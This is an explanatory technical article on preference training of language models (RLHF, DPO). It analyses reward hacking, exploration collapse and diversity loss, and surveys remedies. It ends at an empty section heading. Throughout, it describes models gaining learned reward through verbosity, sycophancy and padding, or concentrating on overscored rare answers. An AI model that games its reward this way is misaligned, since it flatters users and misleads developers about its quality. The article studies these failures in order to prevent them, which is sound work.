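# Reward hacking and exploration collapse when language models are trained on preference pairs

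## Preference pairs, learned rewards and exploration

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is not much use as an assistant. Further training turns it into one, and much of that training relies on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a judge preferred. Developers use comparisons because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The standard way to train on these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

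Training on preference pairs can go wrong in two characteristic ways. The model can earn high scores with responses that aren't better, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also settle on a few kinds of response early in training and stop producing the others before anyone can find out whether they are better, which is exploration collapse. Both problems arise partly because the model writes much of the text it learns from.

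### One prompt, from comparison to update

A language model fine-tuned on example conversations will answer the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" instead of adding more questions like it. It might produce two responses for a labeller to compare. One explains in two sentences that green chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments. The other wrongly attributes the change to frost, in four paragraphs with headings and a friendly opening. A labeller with forty more pairs to compare might pick the longer, incorrect response.

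According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 example conversations, then 33,000 prompts with compared responses, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method others followed. Each comparison label records only which of two responses the labeller preferred. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, and that human judges are known to favour long or flattering ones. Some projects ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but then reduce the answer to a plain choice between the two.

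The next step turns these choices into scores. Developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The score of a response is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100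 points to every response to a prompt would not change these probabilities, and a high score alone does not mean that a response is good.

The model also treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a single underlying quality. If half the labellers want brevity and half want detail, the model combines both preferences into one score.

Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

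With the reward model in place, the language model goes back into training. In this role it is the policy, written $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers keep a frozen copy from before this stage as the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

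The first term is the average learned reward, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over responses generated by the policy, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's fitted parameters. The second term is the KL penalty, which is also averaged over prompts. For each prompt, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and reference agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that the policy generates ten times as often as the reference did is penalized by $0.1\times\ln 10$, or about 0.23 points of reward.

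The training program cannot differentiate through the writing of a response, so it proceeds by trial. The policy writes responses to the leaf question, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated policy then writes the next batch. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How well it preserves variety depends on $\beta$ and on the exact optimum of the objective.

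### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip most of this machinery. The objective has an exact solution, and in that solution the reward of a response is tied to how far the policy has moved its probability away from the reference. They put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score and obtained a loss that involves no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

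$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is now the set of labelled pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Each term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does and negative if it gives a lower one. Minimising the loss widens the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have more weight in each update.

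Unlike RLHF, standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no scoring model or fresh samples during training, so it runs much like ordinary fine-tuning. These pairs are offline data, meaning they are collected once before training. DPO also has online versions, which use pairs collected from the changing policy as it trains. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several comparisons, possibly because it trains on the policy's current responses, but that developers of leading models still use DPO because it is much simpler.

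DPO still has the problems of a learned reward, though, because the policy now contains one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists both DPO and reinforcement learning among the methods that push a policy into a reward's blind spots. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between its terms for the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

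### Reward hacking, exploration collapse and diversity loss

Reward hacking means gaining learned reward through responses that are no better by the true reward. The true reward is how good a response is by the standard the labellers were trying to apply. If thousands of labels favour headings and length, as the leaf label did, the reward model will score those features highly and the policy will learn to produce them. Wang and colleagues list verbosity and sycophancy among the common forms of reward hacking. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth.

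The exact boundary of reward hacking is less settled. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under this definition, a stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in one order and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. In the paper's example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values to the owner are 1 and 2. The definition sets a very strict test, because once all randomised policies are allowed, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

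Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by its harm to the true reward. They start from a proxy reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This gives a usable threshold, but it excludes a policy that first improves on the reference model and then loses half the gain by padding its answers. A looser definition that counts such padding as hacking seems more useful for following a training run.

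Exploration means trying responses whose value is still uncertain, so that the policy can learn from them. Exploration collapse occurs when the policy's samples narrow during training until better responses no longer come up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, attributes this to a loop in which updates reinforce the responses that won, which concentrates the policy and leaves fewer alternatives to reinforce next time. Researchers usually track this with entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over tokens or responses. In one run of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) calls the same premature narrowing entropy collapse. Falling entropy alone does not show that the policy has missed anything, since the responses it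 dropped may have been bad.

Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of a trained model's outputs, whatever its cause. Many papers call it mode collapse.

Each of the three can occur without the others, though people often conflate them. For example, a policy that pads its answers across many topics and styles is hacking a reward that favours length, but its output is still varied, and it may have found the padding because it kept exploring.

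For collapse without hacking there is a neat demonstration by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*. They put an agent built on the Gemini 3 Flash model into a five-by-five maze for 20 episodes and let it keep written reflections on earlier attempts. The agent found a route to a reward of 40 and repeated it. It never found the cell worth 80, which a version without memory sometimes reached by wandering about. The 40 points were real, so there was no hacking. (The model's weights never changed either, which makes the maze an illustration of the pattern and not evidence about preference training.)

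Examples of exploration collapse without diversity loss are harder to construct, because any narrowing reduces some kind of variety. Whether the loss is visible depends on the measure of diversity. A coding model may vary its variable names and comments as much as before while using the same slow algorithm in every program, and a measure based on wording would show no change.

A model can lose diversity without reward hacking or exploration collapse. Offline DPO never samples from the policy during training, so there is no exploration to collapse, but the trained model may still tell the same joke whenever someone asks for one. If the joke is good, the reward is not at fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measure of single outputs can detect this, because each output scores well on its own. The loss is visible only when many outputs are compared.

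### Two arms and a greedy learner

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the standard toy problem for showing why a learner should sometimes try an option that looks worse. Suppose there are two arms. Arm A pays one coin with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5, but the learner does not know this. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average payout so far.

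With probability $0.4\times0.5=20\%$, arm A fails on its single trial and arm B pays. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1. B's average can never fall to 0 after that payment, so the learner pulls B forever. It loses a tenth of a coin per round on average, or 1,000 coins over 10,000 rounds. More rounds do not help, because correcting the mistake would take data from arm A, which the learner never pulls again.

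The 20% is a minimum, because both arms fail at first in another 20% of cases. If the learner breaks ties at random, it then stays permanently with whichever arm gives a reward first. That is arm B five times in eleven, which adds another 9 percentage points.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the failure to the interactive nature of the problem. Picking the best-fitting option works well when the data do not depend on what the learner does, but here they do. The text recommends never discarding an option that might be the best on the basis of a few samples. A longer trial period at the start does not fully solve the problem, because the greedy learner can still permanently abandon the better option after trying each one several times. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes the proof of this as an exercise.

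A little incidental experimentation does not solve the problem either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a stream of people who each make a fixed number of choices in a row, see everyone's earlier results and experiment only for their own benefit. In every instance of the two-armed model, the crowd has a positive probability of giving up on the better arm, however many choices each person makes.

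### From two arms to every possible response

RLHF is close to a bandit problem in which each complete response is an arm and receives one score at the end. A greedy bandit learner can get stuck on a worse arm because it sees rewards only for the arms it tries, and RLHF has the same problem because training scores only the responses that the policy writes. Suppose most people prefer a short explanation of why leaves change color in autumn. If the policy has nearly stopped writing that explanation, there will be few chances to discover that people prefer it.

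If each possible response is an arm, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ arms for responses of 100 tokens, too many to try even once each. Li and colleagues add that a language-model agent has no fixed list of actions to check for ones it has not tried. But having many arms can also help a greedy learner. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) defends the greedy learner as a valid baseline when there are many arms and little time, and Banihashem and colleagues cite results in which it does well because a great many arms are nearly optimal, or because the situations it meets are varied enough. A good answer has thousands of good phrasings, prompts vary a great deal, and what a model learns from one response carries over to similar ones. So the bandit example proves that pure exploitation can fail, but it gives no reason to expect failure on a fifth of all prompts.

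A language model also starts from a much better position than the learner at the slot machine. The reference model already puts most of its probability on sensible text, and the policy samples at random instead of always choosing the most likely response, so alternatives become rarer gradually instead of disappearing all at once as arm A did. But starting from the reference model makes it hard to learn responses that the model rarely gives, because an update can only reinforce a response that has been sampled. If the reference model gives an unusual but excellent response with probability one in a million, only about one in 60,000 batches of sixteen samples will contain it.

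The most important difference from a bandit problem is that sampling a new response yields only the reward model's estimate, whereas pulling an arm yields a true payout. For a response unlike anything in the labelled pairs, that estimate is an extrapolation, and its reliability depends on coverage (how well the responses in the data represent those the policy might produce). In mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and supply a verifiable reward, but no such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. For those requests, only a new comparison by a judge adds knowledge of the true reward. Exploration against a frozen reward model is a search for high scores, some of which will be the reward model's mistakes.

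## How the standard objective concentrates a model on few answers

Preference training tends to make a model's answers better and more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), and others have found it since. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell had a model trained with DPO write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories were fluent, but the doctor often had the same name, gender and relationship to the patient.

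Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran a much larger survey. They gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times. They then converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two responses with the same embedding have a similarity of 1. For 79% of combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

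A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 found between responses to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to one request will also score above that range. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses from 43 of the same models to build a harder comparison. They paired answers to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs exceed 0.8, roughly two to three times that share, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them. People compared time to a river long before language models existed, and nobody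 has a matching set of human answers to compare with this figure.

Neither study isolates preference training as the cause. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data and contamination among the other candidates. Comparing one model before and after training gives better evidence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model trained on real user requests against a learned reward, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. Diversity of meaning, measured from embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of functionally distinct answers barely changed (4.01 before, 3.96 and 3.88 after, with standard errors near 0.25), and the variety of word sequences rose. This is a modest loss of diversity in one small model, but the mathematics of the objective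 points to a far more drastic one.

### The optimum in closed form

Writing the reward and the KL penalty for a single prompt as one sum, and omitting the prompt from the notation, gives:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

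$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this solution, so DPO has the same optimum if it fits the preferences perfectly.

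Training, on this view, pulls the policy towards a fixed target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the target is itself varied, and they answer by comparing two responses at a time, because $Z$ then cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reward gap sits inside an exponential, and $\beta$, usually a small number, divides it.

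### From a slim majority to near-certainty

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two good explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One starts from chlorophyll and the other from the shorter days, and 55% of people prefer the chlorophyll version. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. At the optimum for $\beta=0.1$, the odds of producing the chlorophyll version are $(0.55/0.45)^{10}$, or 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If 60% of people prefer it, the probability is 98%. The table gives the odds for other majorities and values of $\beta$.

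| Share preferring the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 520 million to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

The policy reproduces the split in the population only at $\beta=1$. Slocum and colleagues, who proved the general version of this result, say $\beta$ usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 in preference training. GX-Chen and colleagues treat 0.001 as a common setting too. At that setting, a score gap of 0.1 makes one response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The effect depends on the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

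No trained model is as extreme as the right-hand column. Qwen3-1.7B lost only a little diversity of meaning and kept about four distinct answers, presumably because training stops long before the policy reaches its target. Each further training step still pushes the policy toward that target.

Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If the second explanation blamed frost, and 40% of labellers chose it because they were tired or misinformed, a model that gave the correct explanation 98% of the time would be much better than one that gave it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Labellers disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Giving the majority some extra weight removes this noise, as a vote would. The harm comes when both answers are good and the disagreement is a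 matter of taste, and a Bradley-Terry score doesn't distinguish this case from noise.

The scores are also least reliable when responses are similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of 750 responses and each of 500 response pairs, then compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. Agreement dropped markedly for responses that people rated about equally good. A reward model may well score two such responses 0.2 points apart for no good reason. If the two were equally likely before training, that gap at $\beta=0.1$ is enough to give the higher-scored response 88% of their combined probability.

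### Equal scores preserve the reference model's imbalance

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so their ratio in the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives the chlorophyll explanation fifteen times as often as the one about shorter days. If people like both equally, the optimum also gives it fifteen times as often. Relaxing the penalty doesn't change this ratio, although it is a common proposal for restoring variety because it lets the policy move away from the reference model.

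Verifiable rewards often produce exact ties, which are rare among learned scores, because every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration under such rewards, describes the result as a systematic neglect of rare but correct solutions, some of which may use a different line of reasoning. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that better exploration would not fix this, because a rare solution stays rare at the optimum even after the policy has found it.

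When the rarer response is also slightly better, $\beta$ determines which one the trained model produces more often. Suppose 55% of people prefer the shorter-days explanation, which starts out fifteen times rarer than the chlorophyll one. At $\beta=0.1$, the preference multiplies its odds by 7.4, and the chlorophyll version stays ahead by 2 to 1. At $\beta=0.05$, the preference multiplies its odds by 55, and the shorter-days version leads by 3.7 to 1. The two are equally likely at $\beta\approx0.074$. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a simulation with two high-reward answers, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at $\beta=0.132$, and the trained policy's most likely answer did change between 0.15 and 0.10. But a developer uses one $\beta$ for all prompts, and the value that balances two explanations of autumn leaves will leave one response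 much more likely than the other in most other pairs. If labellers also favour familiar-sounding text, the rarer response will seldom have even this small advantage.

For these reasons, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the standard objective itself leads to collapse. They call a solution varied if it gives all high-reward responses high probability. They argue that under common settings the objective's exact optimum is not varied, even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation.

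### Possible, but hardly ever

A proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. The paper derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that if the reference model gives every response some probability, then $\pi^*(y)$ is a positive number multiplied by an exponential, which is always positive. Every response therefore keeps some probability, so the policy cannot become deterministic.

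The proof is correct, but "not zero" is a weak guarantee. In the 55% example at $\beta=0.01$, the less popular explanation keeps a probability of about one in 520 million. A training run that sampled a million answers to that prompt would have a 0.2% chance of producing it even once. For a user, or for a training run that learns only from what it samples, that probability is effectively zero. The paper's further conclusion, that the policy cannot collapse onto a few responses, holds only if "collapse" means giving all other responses a probability of exactly zero.

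These probabilities depend on the prompt, however. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for metaphors again with reworded requests, such as one telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 34%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Rewording a request may draw out answers that a model almost never gives to the plain version. This helps users more than it helps training, because training scores what the policy writes for the training prompts.

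### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the standard penalty uses only the reverse direction. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averages over the policy's responses, so a response that the policy has dropped contributes nothing. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses and becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to a response the reference model often writes. The usual account, which Lambert also gives, is that minimising forward KL spreads a model over all the peaks of a target distribution ("mode covering"), while minimising reverse KL lets it settle on one ("mode seeking"). Switching the penalty to forward KL therefore looks like an easy way to keep the model from concentrating on few answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers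 on verifiable rewards have neglected such alternatives because they focus on reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the intuition behind the swap. That intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will either sit on one peak or stretch across both, depending on the direction of the divergence. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so fully minimising either divergence produces the target distribution.

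A forward KL penalty also changes what the target is. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their ratio from the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks, $\Lambda$ moves down towards the highest reward, and the best-scoring response takes nearly everything. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make a similar argument for the whole family of f-divergences, to which both directions of KL belong. Whichever member a developer picks, the reference model's imbalance carries over into the result.

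Switching to forward KL still reduces the concentration. In the 55% example, forward KL gives the more popular explanation 81% at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 88% under reverse KL. At $\beta=0.01$, the less popular one keeps 2.4% instead of one part in 520 million. Under forward KL, the probability of a lower-scoring response falls roughly in proportion to $\beta$ rather than exponentially. This holds for bad responses as well as good ones, which may be why the experiments disagree with the intuition. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

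Forward KL, measured from the target to the policy, can also be the training loss instead of a penalty. Minimizing it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on samples from the target, but there is no direct way to draw those samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this training on reasoning tasks by building a small, reward-weighted target distribution within each group of sampled responses. Covering every peak of the target helps only if the target has several peaks, so the choice of target still matters.

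### Changing the target

Slocum and colleagues start by splitting the KL penalty in two:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards the policy for spreading out. The sum penalises text that the reference model would be unlikely to write. In the standard objective $\beta$ multiplies both, so a developer who wants less deference to the reference model must also accept less reward for variety. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, and leaves $\beta$ on the other term. The optimum is then:

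$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives the standard result. With $\beta=0.1$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the 55% majority's share from 88% to 73%, and raising it to 1 lowers the share to 55%. This resembles raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's choice of each next token, but raising $\alpha$ flattens the distribution over whole responses and preserves their ranking.

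Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on real preference pairs by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF. They compared it with DPO at various temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity, and it gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. Against DPO with more refined sampling methods, it won six of the nine. On difficult grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, a model trained this way beat standard DPO by 10%, but DPO was best on easy and medium problems. Quality fell as $\alpha$ rose, and the best settings were well below $\alpha=1$, so proportional representation of the population's preferences remains a theoretical property of the method that users would not want in practice.

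Xiao and colleagues aim for that property, which they call preference matching. They are less concerned with small values of $\beta$ than with the reference model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two responses, but the reference model gives it only 10% of the pair's combined probability. Even at $\beta=1$, the optimum gives it odds of 1.5 to 9, or 14%. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one response almost no probability, and so does the optimum, whether a minority or a majority prefers that response. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so length alone makes a response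 less probable, and a lopsided ratio need not mean that the reference model favours one opinion.

Their remedy drops the reference model and keeps only the entropy term, with a weight of 1 (soft preference learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$). The optimal policy then matches the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice the policy also produced nonsense, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless and nothing else held it to natural language. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty (predictable text has low perplexity). Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to responses whose probability under the reference model meets a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. With a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on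 Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The mismatch is measured against the reward model's preferences, not people's, so the policy also reproduces the reward model's errors.

A different approach leaves the objective alone and edits the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call theirs Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. In each batch, it picks out the responses that score above a threshold $\tau$ and takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$. Every other response above the threshold then receives a new reward:

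$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

A good response gets a larger bonus the rarer it is in the reference model. Substituting $\bar r$ into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all responses above the threshold end up equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on both kinds of reward. In the verifiable task, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and either answer earned full reward. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended in a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two in nearly equal numbers. On the creative requests with a learned reward, described above, MARA averaged 4.14 distinct answers with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, compared with 3.88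 for RLOO. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, also rose, from 1.28 with RLOO to 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one. But diversity of meaning stayed at about 0.19, below the original model's 0.22.

One reason may be that MARA equalises probability across individual responses rather than across ideas. An idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings would receive a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one. The method also treats all responses above the threshold as equally good, which is safe when a program has checked the answers but riskier when a reward model has only estimated their quality.

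The integer task has a puzzling feature. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the base model's proportions, yet most runs lost one answer entirely. Unless the base model was already extremely lopsided, the path of training must have added to the narrowing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. When a policy follows the gradient of its average reward, the log-ratio of two outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

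$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another correct answer with probability 0.2 and a wrong answer the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The common one gets a push of 0.12 and the rare one a push of 0.04, so the common one pulls further ahead although it is no better.

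With a KL penalty, exact optimisation would end at $\pi^*$, where equally good answers keep their original proportions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the penalty merely opposes it, but this is too strong because their equation omits the penalty. In practice, however, training is approximate and finite, and a rare answer can disappear from the samples long before the penalty restores it.

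Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. Without a KL penalty, the policy then converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark where several hypotheses fit the same evidence and a program can list them all. The share of valid hypotheses that the trained model recovered rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% in a task about genetic interactions. In causal inference, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the size of the sample group and the cap on the correction. The method also found more high-scoring candidates in a molecular design task.

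All of those rewards come from a program or a simulation, and Sinha and colleagues did not test the method on preference rewards. Applying it to them would first require deciding which answers count as the same, because sixteen answers to an open-ended request will usually all differ in wording. Each would then have a frequency of one in sixteen, and dividing by that frequency would not change how they compare. A target proportional to reward also requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack because only the differences between them matter. Adding 100 to every score would preserve those differences but make the target almost uniform over good and bad answers.

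## How gaps in the preference data lead to reward hacking

The standard objective concentrates a policy on the highest-scoring responses, even when every score is right. But some scores are wrong, and the largest errors tend to be on kinds of response that rarely appear in the preference pairs. Training then moves probability towards responses whose scores are too high.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Labellers have compared A and B with other answers many times, and the reward model correctly scores both at 1.0. C appeared in only a few pairs. Its score is 1.1, but its true reward is 0.5. The formula for the optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, which gives:

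| | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 60% | 51% | 4% |
| Share of B | 30% | 26% | 2% |
| Share of C | 10% | 23% | 94% |
| Mean learned reward | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Mean true reward | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

A developer who watched only the learned reward would see it improve in each column. At β = 0.1 the policy is already hacking the reward, but it has not narrowed, since it spreads its samples over the three answers slightly more evenly than the reference model did. At β = 0.02 it has also narrowed, and the two better answers together make up about one sample in seventeen. Both the hacking and the narrowing result from a single scoring error on a rare answer.

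### Why errors gather on rare responses

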